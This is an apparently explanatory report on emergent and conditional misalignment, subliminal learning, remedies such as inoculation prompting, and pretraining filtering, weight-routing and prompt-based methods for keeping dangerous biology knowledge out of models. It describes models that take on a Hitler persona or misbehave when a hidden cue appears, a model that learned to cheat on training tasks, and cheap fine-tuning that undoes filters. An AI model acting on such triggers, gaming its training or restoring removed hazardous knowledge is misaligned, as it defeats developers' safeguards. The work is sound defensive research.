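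A common explanation for emergent misalignment is that the model learns what kind of assistant would give the answers it was fine-tuned on, then acts like that assistant everywhere. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, found some support for a shared cause, since fine-tuning shifted the activations in similar ways for the training prompts and for unrelated test prompts. But the amount of misconduct varied across questions, so a single change of character is probably too simple an explanation.

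A model can also learn a harmful character from harmless facts. In another experiment, Betley and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 on 90 questions about tastes and biography, with individually harmless answers that were true of Adolf Hitler, such as Wagner as a favourite composer. All 90 answers used an unusual format, and the researchers mixed them with 3,000 ordinary examples.

*Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) reports that when a prompt used the special format, models trained on this data called themselves Hitler 31% of the time and gave misaligned answers to 11% of general questions. Without the format, they behaved normally. If a filter judges each example separately, there are no grounds for removing any of the 90 training examples.

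Biographical facts seem to have more effect when they all describe the same person. *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* (2026) put such facts in the prompt instead of the training data. Facts about one historical figure shifted a model's internal judgement of that figure's beliefs more than a mix of facts about several figures did.

### Subliminal learning

In subliminal learning, a trait passes from one model to another through data that has nothing to do with it. Cloud and colleagues reported this in 2025, and Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, describe the usual procedure:

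1. A "teacher" model receives an instruction to love a certain animal, then continues lists of random numbers.
2. A program discards every answer that contains anything other than numbers and separators.
3. A "student" model trains on 10,000 of the remaining answers, without seeing the teacher's instruction.
4. The researchers ask the student about its favourite animal.

In one experiment by Cloud and colleagues, training a model on another model's output raised the share of answers naming a wolf from 8.9% to 50.4%. They also passed on misaligned behaviour this way, so a developer who uses this kind of training could spread a fault that no reader or content filter would notice.

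Small statistical preferences in the teacher's output seem to carry the trait. *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (2026) replaced every number in the teacher's lists with one drawn at random, based only on how often the teacher started a list with each number. In small models, these lists still passed on 40 to 92% of the effect, after subtracting the result for control lists. *Subliminal Learning as Trait-Direction Drift* (2026) found that about five tokens per answer carried some 70% of the signal. *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026) shows that the student may pick up a similar trait instead of the teacher's own, so testing only for the known fault isn't enough.

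But the effect is easy to disrupt. *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026) notes that teacher and student must share a base model, and that most of the transfer disappears if training skips the few positions where teachers with different traits would choose different tokens. Nief and colleagues found that the transfer also depended on the system prompt, the standing instruction that precedes a conversation. With an empty prompt in place of the one used in training, the wolf figure fell from 50.4% to 12.9%.

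They call the effect an artifact of LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that saves computing resources by leaving the original weights unchanged and training a small set of additional ones. The effect disappeared when they trained all the weights. "Artifact" may be too strong a word, because Cloud and colleagues also found the effect in OpenAI models, though Nief and colleagues point out that OpenAI doesn't publish how its fine-tuning service works. LoRA is also very widely used. A developer can avoid most of the risk by not training a model on the output of a faulty model built from the same base model.

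### Comparing the remedies

When developers can identify the bad examples, such as the 6,000 insecure programming answers, deleting them is the cleanest remedy. Deletion works less well for tendencies spread through a corpus, and there may be no bad examples to delete when the harm comes from number lists or harmless facts. *Anatomy of Post-Training* (2026) planted undesirable traits in post-training data and found that deleting individual tokens was less reliable for broad traits than steering or changing the instructions during training.

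Labels let a model learn from harmful text while marking that text as bad. Maini and colleagues inserted a special marker at random places in harmful passages. As the trained model generated text, a program looked one token ahead and dropped the half of the possible continuations most likely to lead to the marker. With labels in pretraining, about 8% of harmful requests succeeded after fine-tuning on maths, compared with about 30% when the researchers introduced the labels only after pretraining, during fine-tuning.

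Counterbalancing, or adding good examples, worked well in pretraining for Tice and colleagues, but it can hide a problem in fine-tuning. Dubiński and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on mixtures of insecure code and helpful chats. On standard questions, fewer than 0.4% of answers were misaligned, even when 90% of the data was insecure code. When a system prompt asked for answers in the form of code, the rate was 25.0%. It was still 22.3% when only 20% of the data was insecure.

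The cue can also be a topic unrelated to code, such as fish. After training on a mixture in which 20% of the examples were fish recipes with poisonous ingredients, the model gave no misaligned answers to ordinary questions, but it gave them 8.7% of the time when asked about boredom on a fishing trip. Something in the prompt always distinguished the good examples from the bad ones, so the good examples seem to have taught the model when to behave badly.

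Developers can also change the instruction that accompanies the bad examples, a method called inoculation prompting. If the prompt asks for the bad behaviour, the model can learn to follow that instruction instead of learning to behave badly in general. Dubiński and colleagues added an instruction to the Hitler data telling the model to adopt an unexpected character when role-playing. This suppressed the Hitler character in nine of ten models when they ran without a system prompt. But when given the same instruction, those nine called themselves Hitler almost every time, and some did so even when told never to adopt an unexpected character.

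The same problem affects one of the original controls, GPT-4.1 trained on insecure code for a legitimate purpose. It looked normal on standard questions but gave misaligned answers 7.1% of the time when the prompt mentioned preparing a class. Models trained on secure code stayed near zero in both cases. Inoculation works better when the model wrote the training examples. In a test with deliberately false trivia answers, using such examples reduced misalignment from 21.6% to 11.6% when the prompt included the training instruction.

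A short corrective fine-tune trains a model on good behaviour after it has learned bad behaviour, but some prompts can still bring out the bad behaviour. In *RealToxicityPrompts*, Gehman, Gururangan and colleagues (2020) found that further training on clean text made models less toxic when they wrote freely, but that some prompts still led to toxic text. For the model trained on insecure code, fine-tuning on 10,000 good chats nearly eliminated misaligned answers on standard questions, but 0.41% of answers were still misaligned under the coding prompt.

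That is a large improvement and may be enough for some uses, but it may not be enough for a model that acts on its own. *Alignment midtraining for animals* (2026) describes an Anthropic study of models that had learned to cheat on their training tasks. After standard safety training, one model behaved well in chat but still misbehaved as an agent. Documents that broke the link between this kind of cheating and being a bad AI removed the wider misconduct.

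If the developer controls the fine-tuning, stopping it earlier may avoid the problem. Schreiber and Goldstein found that models usually learned to write insecure code before they became misaligned. Five of seven affected runs had a stopping point where the model had learned at least 90% of the task and showed no significant misalignment. They tested the models on standard prompts, so the result doesn't rule out bad behaviour after a cue.

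Each remedy needs a test aimed at the way it is likely to fail.

| Remedy | Result that would show it had failed |
|---|---|
| Removing bad text | The tendency remains, or the model recognises toxicity less well and follows more harmful requests after harmless fine-tuning |
| Keeping it with labels | The model writes harmful text while giving the warning label a low probability |
| Counterbalancing | Bad behaviour returns when a prompt resembles the bad examples in topic, format or dialect |
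| Changing the framing instruction | Bad behaviour returns under that instruction, a similar one or its opposite |
| Short corrective fine-tune | Bad behaviour returns after a cue from the old data, during work as an agent or after further harmless fine-tuning |

The tester should run the same prompts on a control model trained on harmless data of the same kind, because some fine-tuning makes models slightly worse whatever the content. If misaligned answers occur at a rate of 0.41%, the tester needs about 730 answers to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one, even with the right cue.

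## Keeping dangerous knowledge out during pretraining

Filtering is more promising against dangerous know-how than against prejudice or bad behaviour, because the steps of a laboratory method appear in relatively few documents. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) suggests that this is why its biology filter worked well even though filters for toxic text had mixed results.

A developer who wants to keep a subject out of a model can follow five steps:

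1. **Choose a proxy domain.** Small research models can't do anything dangerous, so researchers remove a harmless subject that resembles the dangerous one. They also pick a neighbouring subject that the model should keep.
2. **Label text.** Experts or a large language model label a sample of text as on or off the subject. The developer trains a small classifier on the sample, because running a large model over the whole corpus would cost too much.
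3. **Set the threshold.** The classifier gives each text a score, and the developer decides which score is high enough for removal.
4. **Train.** The developer trains one model on the remaining text and, for comparison, another on the unfiltered text.
5. **Check the losses.** The developer tests both models on the target subject, its neighbour and general knowledge, then fine-tunes the filtered model on the target subject to see how quickly the knowledge returns.

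Medicine is a popular proxy for dangerous knowledge because even a small model learns enough of it to measure. Biology is the subject most closely related to medicine, so the amount of biology knowledge the model loses shows how cleanly the filter separates the two.

### Precision and recall

Two numbers describe a filter's mistakes. Precision is the share of removed documents that really are about the target subject, and recall is the share of documents about the target subject that the filter removes:

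$$\text{precision} = \frac{\text{target documents removed}}{\text{all documents removed}}, \qquad \text{recall} = \frac{\text{target documents removed}}{\text{all target documents}}.$$

In *Deep Ignorance*, the keyword list that O'Brien and colleagues ran before their biology classifier had a precision of 44% and a recall of 98%. Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Data Filtering*, mistakenly attribute these figures to the classifier. The table applies the figures to an imaginary corpus of one million documents, of which 10,000 are about dangerous biology.

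| | Dangerous biology | Other subjects | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Removed | 9,800 | 12,473 | 22,273 |
| Kept | 200 | 977,527 | 977,727 |
| Total | 10,000 | 990,000 | 1,000,000 |

The filter removes more harmless documents than dangerous ones, and 200 dangerous documents still get through.

The keyword filter's precision is probably much lower than 44% on ordinary web text. O'Brien and colleagues measured the 44% on a test set in which about 36% of the documents were about the target subject. When the subject is rarer, the filter finds fewer true cases for each false alarm. In the pretraining corpus, the keyword list flagged 8.42% of documents, or 84,200 in every million. If 9,800 of those were about dangerous biology, the precision would be only about 12%.

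The figure of 10,000 dangerous documents per million, or 1%, is a guess, but it is close to one result from the same project. The researchers cut 0.94% of the corpus when they ran both the list and the classifier and removed only documents that the classifier scored above 0.5. A developer can estimate the true precision by checking a random sample of the removed documents by hand.

Lowering a classifier's threshold catches more of the documents it is meant to remove, but also removes more of the others. In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) report that one medical classifier had 94% precision and 51% recall at a high threshold, and 45% precision and 99% recall at a low one. They used the low threshold for filtering because a model can learn from every medical document that gets through. At the threshold with the best balance of precision and recall, 15% of the medical documents would have stayed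 in the corpus.

Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, flipped some of their classifier's labels at random and found that the effectiveness of filtering dropped sharply with the first few errors, then levelled off. They also found that a poor classifier can still make a good filter if the developer sets a low threshold and has enough compute. The filter then removes a lot of harmless text too, but a large model can learn ordinary subjects from what is left, though the more aggressive filters made the models worse at everything.

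It is uncertain whether missed documents become a bigger problem as models grow. Shilov and colleagues cite a finding that about 250 poisoned documents can be enough to poison a model of any size, which would mean that larger models need more accurate filters. But the poisoned documents all taught the same simple behaviour, while missed documents about biology would each contain different facts, so the comparison is loose. Rathi and Radford found that filtering became more effective as models grew to 1.8 billion weights, but they warn that much more capable models might learn from the few samples that get through.

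### Filtering whole documents

O'Brien and colleagues built their filter in two stages. First, they had a language model extract technical terms from 15,231 papers that the makers of WMDP had selected as related to biological threats. To drop terms that are common across biology, they kept only those with at least 40% of their occurrences in the threat-related papers. The final list of 6,178 terms included "filoviruses", but also "bioinformatics" and "microcephaly". Documents with fewer than two of these terms went straight into the training data, which cleared about 92% of the corpus with little compute.

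The second stage was a classifier trained on 198,184 labelled documents. Some were papers that a language model had rewritten as lectures, exams or articles, so that the classifier would recognise the subject outside scientific journals. The classifier processed long documents in pieces and rejected the whole document if any piece scored above 0.0105, a very low threshold. Building the filter and running both stages over all the data would take 0.83% as much compute as training the model.

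The researchers then trained models with 6.9 billion weights on 550 billion tokens. The first 500 billion came from the web and the last 50 billion from a mixture with more science and question-answering. The strong filter used only the keyword list and removed every document it flagged, 8.42% in the first phase and 9.36% in the second. The weak filter was the same in the first phase but added the classifier in the second, where it removed 4.96%.

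The table shows the percentage of correct answers. Guessing would score about 25% on the two biology tests.

| Test | No filter | Strong filter | Weak filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biology, all four options shown | 43.0 | 35.4 | 34.0 |
| Biology, each answer scored separately | 36.3 | 24.4 | 26.8 |
| Average of four general tests | 56.1 | 55.5 | 57.9 |

The filtered models did no better than guessing when they had to score each answer without seeing the others. They did better when they saw all four options, even though the researchers had left out questions that other models could answer from the options alone. Some relevant knowledge may have remained, or the models may have used other clues in the questions.

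The unfiltered model also scored fairly low on the first test, at 43.0%, compared with 64.6% for Llama 3.1 8B, a model of similar size that Meta trained on far more text. The experiment therefore shows that filtering can stop a fairly weak model from learning the subject, but not how well it would work on a model that learns much more from the same documents.

To test whether the knowledge would return, O'Brien and colleagues fine-tuned the models on papers from the WMDP forget set for about 10,000 steps, or 305 million tokens. The filtered models resisted this more than ten times as well as models protected only after pretraining. Fine-tuning on ordinary Wikipedia text didn't improve the filtered models' biology scores, but it quickly undid circuit breaking, a method that scrambles a finished model's activations on harmful text.

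The attack lasted 10,000 steps because the researchers set its length at two passes over the papers. The number doesn't show that the model would regain the knowledge at that point, or that it would remain without it for much longer. Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) estimate in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* that undoing the filter would cost less than $100 in computing.

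O'Brien and colleagues argue that an attacker would find good training data harder to obtain than computing power. Creating the WMDP datasets and questions cost more than $200,000, and truly dangerous material should be harder to collect. The argument is reasonable for novices, who may not know which papers matter, but less convincing for experts, because the papers in this attack came from PubMed, a public index of biomedical research.

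Filtering also failed when the answer was in the prompt. The researchers had Claude 3.7 Sonnet write 1,000 questions from the abstracts of biology papers, then tested the models with and without the abstracts. The filtered models did well when they could read the abstract. Filtering removes facts but leaves the ability to read and reason about a text, so a filtered model connected to a search engine could look up what it never learned.

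Models with circuit breaking did poorly on these questions even when given the abstract. Combining circuit breaking with filtering gave broader protection than either method alone, but no combination held up when the model was fine-tuned and then given the abstract with the questions. For a model that stays on its provider's servers, the ability to use supplied text can be helpful, because the provider could give approved researchers access to a store of sensitive papers and withhold it from everyone else.

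O'Brien and colleagues also tried teaching the model false biology, hoping it would resist the true facts later. They had Claude rewrite the WMDP papers in two ways. One version changed names and numbers so that a non-expert wouldn't notice, and the other replaced the content with a jumble of school-level cell biology. They mixed these documents into the last phase of training.

The false documents gave no clear benefit over filtering alone, and they often raised scores on the biology questions. Since false statements shouldn't teach true facts, the researchers suspect that the documents made the models familiar enough with biological language to guess better. Claude had also rewritten each paper separately, so the false claims didn't form a consistent account that a model could learn.

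### Filtering single tokens

Document filters remove a whole article even if only one paragraph is about the target subject. They also miss short passages in articles about other subjects, and models can learn from these. Rathi and Radford recall that GPT-2 picked up some French from a few phrases scattered through English web pages. They therefore filtered individual tokens, aiming to remove medical knowledge while keeping the related subject of biology.

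To label the tokens, they used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a model's activations into thousands of features that people can often describe in words. They found 600 features related to medicine in an existing model, Gemma 2 9B. A token counted as medical if it strongly activated at least two of these features. They then extended the label to neighbouring tokens that activated at least one, so that it covered all of a phrase like "insert the catheter", not just the last word.

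Running this on the whole corpus would have taken too much compute, so Rathi and Radford used the labels to train a classifier that needed less. It combined a model that processes text forwards with one that processes it backwards, because the words on both sides can show whether "virus" refers to a disease or a computer program.

They then compared two ways of filtering the labelled tokens. In loss masking, the model still reads the medical tokens, but training doesn't reward it for predicting them. If $m_i$ is 0 for a medical token and 1 for any other, training minimises

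$$-\sum_i m_i \log p(\text{token}_i \mid \text{all earlier tokens}).$$

Removal uses the same loss as loss masking but also replaces each medical token with a placeholder, so the token never enters the model's input. Suppose a travel article says that a tourist caught malaria, names the drug that cured her and then describes her flight home. With loss masking, the drug's name is still in the input when the model learns to predict the sentence about the flight, so the model may still learn something about the drug. Removal prevents this but leaves a gap in the article.

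Rathi and Radford compared the methods by their compute slowdown, which is the compute used to train a filtered model divided by the compute an unfiltered model would need to predict medical text equally well. For models with 1.8 billion weights, the slowdown was about 7,000 for token removal and about 30 for document filtering.

The figure of 7,000 is less certain than it looks because it seems to require extending the trend to models smaller than any in the series. The models ranged from 61 million to 1.8 billion weights, and the amount of training text grew with their size, so the largest took about 900 times as much compute as the smallest. The figure is also based on how well the model predicts medical text, which token filtering affects directly.

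Other tests support the main result. The filtered models scored close to chance on two sets of medical exam questions, while their scores on science and other subjects hardly changed. When asked open questions about health, they sometimes gave fluent but false answers, and one called bone cysts "a type of bacteria". Token filtering slightly lowered the models' biology scores, but it did less damage to biology than document filtering when both made the models equally bad at medicine.

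A model that knows little about a subject should decline questions about it instead of making up answers. Rathi and Radford fine-tuned their chat models to refuse health questions and answer ordinary ones, then tested them on new questions. The model trained with token removal refused about twice as many health questions as the unfiltered model, without refusing noticeably more ordinary ones. The model trained with loss masking refused slightly fewer health questions than the unfiltered one, and the model trained with document filtering refused ordinary questions almost as often as health questions.

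The result for token removal seems to conflict with evidence that models trained on less toxic text are worse at recognising toxicity. Rathi and Radford suggest that the tasks differ because a model can learn to refuse medical questions by detecting words it has rarely or never seen, whereas toxic writing uses common words in a harmful way. Consistent with this, the filtered models could tell medical text from other text but had trouble telling neurology from infectious disease. A developer who wanted a model to answer questions about one and refuse questions about the other would need another method.

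### Confining knowledge to removable weights

Shilov and colleagues take a different approach, letting the model learn the unwanted subject but confining it to weights that the developer can delete. The idea comes from gradient routing, which Cloud and colleagues introduced in 2024. The newer version is SGTM, short for Selective GradienT Masking. In each layer, it reserves a small share of the weights for the unwanted subject. Training then depends on the label of each example:

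| Label | What happens during training | Weights that change |
|---|---|---|
| Unwanted subject | The model uses all its weights to make predictions, but training blocks changes to the ordinary weights | Reserved weights only |
| Confidently harmless | Training sets the reserved weights to zero while the model makes predictions | Ordinary weights only |
| Uncertain or unlabelled | Training proceeds as usual | Both |

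After training, the developer permanently sets the reserved weights to zero. The examples confidently labeled harmless prepare the model for this by training the ordinary weights to work without the reserved ones.

SGTM can tolerate some missed documents because, once training on labelled examples has stored biology knowledge in the reserved weights, an unlabelled biology text also tends to change those weights most. Shilov and colleagues confirmed this kind of specialisation in a small model trained on children's stories in English and Spanish, with Spanish as the unwanted subject. When they switched off the blocking and fed in new stories, the Spanish ones mainly affected the reserved weights.

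They also measured how much Spanish leaked into the ordinary weights. In one run, they left 20% of the Spanish text, or 144 million tokens, unlabelled. After deletion, the model predicted Spanish about as well as an ordinary model that had seen only 965,000 Spanish tokens, less than 1% of the unlabelled amount. If a filter had missed the same text, the model would have learned from all 144 million tokens. The leakage was smaller in larger models, but the largest one tested had only 64 million weights.

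This test covered only labelling errors that left Spanish stories in the unlabelled group. The group of confidently harmless examples contained no Spanish. If a classifier confidently labelled a dangerous document as harmless, training would put its content into the ordinary weights. Developers using SGTM should therefore reserve the harmless label for the safest examples and leave doubtful ones unlabelled.

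In a more realistic test, the researchers trained models with 254 million weights on English Wikipedia and tried to remove biology. They compared SGTM with a weak filter that removed only biology articles and a strict one that also removed medicine, chemistry and the environment. Among models with equal general knowledge, the SGTM model was the worst at predicting biology text.

This took more compute. The SGTM model learned general subjects about as well as an unfiltered model trained with 6% less compute, or 5% in a more detailed breakdown. The cost was larger for subjects close to biology:

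| Method | Compute cost, general subjects | Compute cost, subjects near biology |
|---|---|---|
| SGTM | 5% | 38% |
| Weak filter | −10% | 7% |
| Strict filter | −15% | 67% |

The filters improve performance on general subjects because the researchers trained every model for the same number of steps, so removing biology left more steps for everything else. SGTM preserves more knowledge of medicine and chemistry than the strict filter, but its penalty in those subjects is much larger than the headline 6%.

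SGTM was about as hard to undo as filtering. Restoring the SGTM model's biology knowledge to the unfiltered model's level took 92 million biology tokens of fine-tuning, compared with 85 million for the weak filter and 92 million for the strict one. It took only 13 million for RMU, an unlearning method that disrupts a finished model's activations. The main reason to choose SGTM over a filter is therefore that it tolerates missed documents better. Shilov and colleagues expect SGTM to have the same weakness as filtering when the answer is in the prompt.

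A single training run could also produce two models, one with the reserved weights for approved researchers and one without them for the public. With the standard settings, however, the full model was only as good at biology as a model trained with 85% less compute. Looser settings reduced that shortfall to 30%, and deleting the reserved weights still removed most of the model's biology knowledge. Nobody has tested SGTM on models large enough to have dangerous abilities.

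### Training against the removed documents

A filter normally discards the documents it removes. In DETER, Glarou and Jaggi use some of them to push the model away from the subject during pretraining. Most training steps are ordinary, but after every 50 of them comes a suppression step that makes the removed documents harder to predict. If $\theta$ stands for the weights and $\eta$ for the size of an ordinary step, the two kinds of step are, in simplified form:

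$$\text{ordinary: } \theta \leftarrow \theta - \eta\,\nabla \ell(\text{kept text}), \qquad \text{suppression: } \theta \leftarrow \theta + c\,\eta\,\nabla \ell(\text{removed text}).$$

The plus sign makes the second step increase the loss, which is called gradient ascent. The number $c$ sets the strength of this step, and Glarou and Jaggi set it to 3 for their largest model and 5 for the others. The ordinary steps in between repair much of the damage to the model's performance on other subjects. One suppression step in every 50 adds about 2% to the compute.

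False alarms do more harm in suppression than in filtering, because the model trains against a mislabelled document instead of just not seeing it. Glarou and Jaggi therefore used the high threshold, which had a precision of 94%, to choose documents for suppression, and the low threshold to choose what to filter out.

Training programs usually keep running averages of past gradients to make each step more stable. Glarou and Jaggi kept separate averages for the two kinds of step. When they used shared averages in a model with 113 million weights, its loss on biology text rose by 25.60 instead of 0.57. Sharing the averages also appeared to suppress medicine more thoroughly, but almost all of the extra effect disappeared after a few steps of fine-tuning.

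The table shows the results for models with 1.03 billion weights. Recovery means predicting medical papers as well as an unfiltered model does. The last two columns show how much higher each model's loss was than the unfiltered model's before any fine-tuning.

| Method | Medical tokens needed for recovery | General text | Biology questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Document filtering | 0.10 million | −0.02 | +0.44 |
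| Document filtering, then RMU | 0.15 million | +0.06 | +1.13 |
| Token removal | 0.23 million | +0.06 | +1.01 |
| DETER | 2.09 million | +0.01 | +0.59 |

DETER took about 20 times as much fine-tuning to undo as document filtering, and it damaged the model's knowledge of biology less than RMU or token removal did. The gap with filtering grew with model size, from about three times at 113 million weights. These results are surprising because DETER uses gradient ascent, which has a reputation for ruining models when developers apply it after pretraining. Glarou and Jaggi also found that, in a small model, it did better than six more elaborate ways of suppressing the text.

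Still, 2.09 million tokens is only about 51 training steps in this attack, or 0.01% of the tokens used in pretraining, so DETER would hardly slow down anyone who had suitable medical text and knew how to fine-tune a model. The growth with scale is also less certain because Glarou and Jaggi trained each model only once and changed both the suppression strength and the token-removal rate for the largest size.

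A model that has recovered by this measure can still lack some medical knowledge. When the DETER model with 521 million weights could predict medical papers as well as the unfiltered model, its loss on the answers to medical questions was still 2.32 higher. For document filtering, the gap was 1.54. With either method, an attacker who wanted correct answers would need more fine-tuning than the table suggests.

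### Why the recovery figures can't be ranked

The results for filtering alone show why it would be a mistake to rank all these figures in one list and choose the method with the highest number.

| Study | Target subject | Weights | End of the attack | Result for document filtering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| O'Brien and colleagues | Biology related to threats | 6.9 billion | A fixed 305 million tokens | Resisted throughout |
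| Rathi and Radford | Medicine | 1.8 billion | Same loss on medical papers as the unfiltered model | 1.5 times as many tokens as RMU |
| Shilov and colleagues | Biology | 254 million | Same loss on biology articles as the unfiltered model | 85–92 million tokens |
| Glarou and Jaggi | Medicine | 1.03 billion | Same loss on medical papers as the unfiltered model | 0.10 million tokens |

The last two rows differ by a factor of about 900, although both are for document filtering. SGTM was no harder to undo than the strict filter in its own study, while DETER was 20 times as hard to undo as the filter in its study. The raw token counts, 92 million for SGTM and 2.09 million for DETER, therefore don't show that SGTM is 44 times as hard to undo.

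Part of the difference comes from when the attacks stop. An attack that stops when the filtered model catches up with the unfiltered one will be short if the initial gap was small. In the DETER experiments, document filtering raised the largest model's loss on medical papers by only 0.21. O'Brien and colleagues instead used a fixed amount of training and measured correct answers, which can return at a different rate from the ability to predict text.

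The strength of the attack matters too. The learning rate sets the size of each training step, and a poorly chosen rate can make a weak defence look strong. Glarou and Jaggi tried many rates and reported the fastest recovery for each model. Rathi and Radford also chose the rate that gave the fastest recovery for each model, while O'Brien and colleagues describe using a single rate for their long attacks.

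Nobody fully understands how model size affects the results. Rathi and Radford found that larger filtered models needed less fine-tuning as a share of their pretraining data. Maiwald and colleagues found that this share grew with size in protein models, although they trained all their models on the same amount of data.

How RMU compares with document filtering depends on whether the model it is applied to was already filtered. RMU was easier to undo than filtering when Rathi and Radford, and separately Shilov and colleagues, applied it to unfiltered models. It lasted slightly longer than filtering in the DETER study because Glarou and Jaggi applied it to a model they had already filtered.

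A ratio between two methods in the same study is more informative, as long as the attacks on both were equally well tuned. A fair ranking would need to use the same models, target subject and attacker for every method. Glarou and Jaggi list a comparison with SGTM as future work.

### What developers disclose about their own filtering

Filtering is common in commercial models, but developers have published little about how they do it. Rathi and Radford write that most leading developers use basic filtering for safety, and cite documents from OpenAI, Google and Meta. In 2025, O'Brien and colleagues reviewed such statements and found none that gave precise details of what the developer had removed, how much, how, or how well it had worked. Their review doesn't cover the models of late 2026.

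A statement that a developer "filtered harmful content" could describe anything from a list of blocked websites to a system like the one in *Deep Ignorance*. To assess the filtering, outsiders would need to know the target subjects, the share of documents removed, and the filter's precision and recall on a random sample of the training corpus. They would also need the results of a fine-tuning attack, especially for an open-weight model. A developer could publish all this without releasing the removed documents or the exact keyword list.

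Some developers of biological models are more specific about what they leave out. According to Maiwald and colleagues, the training data for Evo 2, a model of DNA sequences, excludes the genomes of viruses that infect eukaryotes, the group that includes animals and plants. The open version of ESM3, a protein model, excludes a large set of viral proteins.

Maiwald and colleagues tested how easily fine-tuning can undo such a filter. They trained protein models with up to 3 billion weights on data with and without viral proteins. These models predict missing parts of a protein much as a language model predicts words. Filtering made the larger models worse at predicting the effects of mutations in viral proteins but hardly changed their results for other proteins. Fine-tuning on the excluded proteins then restored the lost performance for at most about $80 of computing, even in the largest model.

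## Limiting an association with prompts and filters

If a chatbot is already calling Marta Velden a thief, filtering the training data comes too late for that model. The quickest remedies don't change its weights. The provider can add instructions or examples to the prompt, disturb the model's input when a question touches the subject, or check the answer before the user sees it. These measures suppress an association without removing it, and determined users get past them.

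### Instructions in the system prompt

The simplest limit is a sentence in the system prompt, which developers building a service on a model can add without access to the weights. In *Guardrail Baselines for Unlearning in LLMs*, Thaker, Maurya and colleagues (2024) began questions about Harry Potter with a similar instruction to answer as if the model had never known the books. GPT-4 rated 300 answers for familiarity with the books on a scale from 0 to 5. The instruction halved the score of the 7-billion-weight Llama 2 model, but 20 steps of the fine-tuning that Eldan and Russinovich used on that model lowered it further. Larger models followed the instruction better, and GPT-4 did better with it than any of the Llama 2 models, including the fine-tuned ones.

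An instruction needs no training, but it can affect unrelated questions. With an instruction, the small Llama 2 model's score on HellaSwag, a test of common sense with four options per question, fell from 57.7% to 18.9%, which is worse than guessing. An instruction can also have no effect, as when Thaker and colleagues tried one on TOFU's invented authors and the model's answers didn't change.

These are old models, and newer methods use instructions more selectively. Pan and Wang (2026), in *ICCU*, give the model only the rules that bear on the current question:

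1. A separate model turns each example in the forget set into a single list of numbers, a text embedding. A program groups similar examples and stores the average embedding of each group.
2. A language model reads samples from each group and writes a refusal rule in plain words. The developer can then delete the examples.
3. When a question arrives, the program compares its embedding with the stored averages. If it is far from all of them, the model answers as usual.
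4. If it is close, the program adds the nearest rules to the system prompt. The model writes a candidate answer and a verdict on whether the question matches a rule, and the program replaces the answer with a refusal if it does.

With this method, Qwen3-14B's score on the WMDP biology questions fell from 79.6% to 28.9%, while its score on MMLU, a broad exam covering many subjects, fell only from 74.7% to 73.3%. The model refused 2.8% of the MMLU questions overall, but the rate could be much higher in a related subject such as virology. On TOFU, a version that checks the question in a separate step wrongly refused up to 8% of the questions it should have answered, which, like the blocked ones, are about invented authors.

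### Examples placed in the prompt

Examples in a prompt can also counteract something a model learned. Pawelczyk, Neel and Lakkaraju (2023), in *In-Context Unlearning*, apply this to models fine-tuned for tasks such as labelling film reviews as positive or negative. Suppose a reviewer asks a company to delete a review from its training data. The company starts every prompt with that review and the wrong label, adds two to six other reviews with correct labels, and ends with the new review it wants labelled. The wrong label should cancel the extra confidence the model has about a review it trained on. The correctly labelled reviews keep the wrong label from distorting the model's other answers.

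The method requires control of the prompt but not access to the model's weights. The researchers tested whether the model's loss on the deleted examples still differed from the loss of models never trained on them. In 14 of 16 comparisons, their method hid the difference better than gradient ascent, which changes the weights.

The method did more damage on a question-answering task, where the researchers replaced the right answers with random ones. They set their test to raise false alarms 1% of the time, so guessing would also detect 1% of the deleted examples. With ten deletions, detection fell from 2.47%, already close to the guessing rate, to 1.40%, but the model's accuracy on new questions fell from 72.2% to 60.3%.

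Every deletion makes the prompt longer, so large requests are impractical. The company also has to keep the data it promised to delete and send it with every question, so a user might get the model to reveal it. *Answer When Needed, Forget When Not* (2024) objects that the method was tested mainly on text classification and that teaching a model to give wrong answers isn't forgetting. The second objection is decisive for a case like Velden's, because the prompt would have to pair "Who took the money from Lindenhof School?" with a random answer, which might accuse someone else.

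### Corrupting the embeddings of relevant prompts

In *Large Language Model Unlearning via Embedding-Corrupted Prompts*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2024) present ECO, a method designed to keep a model from using what it knows about a subject by corrupting prompts about it so that the model can't make sense of them. They first train a small language model as a classifier to recognise prompts about the unwanted subject, and choose a threshold using held-out prompts. If a prompt scores above the threshold, a program adds noise to the embedding of each token before the main model processes it. Other prompts go through unchanged.

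The noise has a strength $\sigma$, which the developer tunes in advance. Let $d(\sigma)$ be the gap between the model's score with that much noise and the score expected from a model that never learned the subject, such as 25% on WMDP. The developer tries slightly more and slightly less noise, then adjusts the strength:

$$\sigma_{\text{new}} = \sigma - \eta\,\frac{d(\sigma+\mu) - d(\sigma-\mu)}{2\mu}.$$

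Here $\mu$ is the size of the trial change and $\eta$ controls the size of the adjustment. If more noise gives a smaller gap, the fraction is negative and the strength goes up. This only requires running the model, so it takes much less compute than training it.

Once the classifier has recognised a prompt, the provider could show a refusal. Liu and colleagues use noise instead because they want the outputs to meet the retraining standard, and a model that had never seen the material wouldn't refuse.

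ECO lowered Zephyr-7B's score on the WMDP biology questions from 64.2% to 24.7% and left its MMLU score at 58.9%. The unlearning method RMU lowered the two scores to 29.7% and 57.5%. ECO was also more precise. When the researchers used RMU to unlearn the law questions in MMLU, the score on jurisprudence, which they wanted to keep, fell from 74.1% to 37.0%, but it didn't change with ECO. The same noise strength worked on 100 models with up to 236 billion weights, so larger models take hardly any more effort. But only whoever runs the model can use ECO, because a customer who can only send text can't alter the embeddings.

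ECO depends on its classifier. If the classifier misses a prompt, the model answers as it would without ECO, and if it flags a harmless one, the user may get a confused answer with no explanation. Pan and Wang tested a simpler classifier, trained on TOFU questions in English. It recognised every question about the 20 forgotten authors in English, but only 49.2% in French and 11.3% in Russian. Their own method, which uses a multilingual embedding model, recognised at least 93% in both French and Russian. A provider should therefore test its classifier in every language its users write in.

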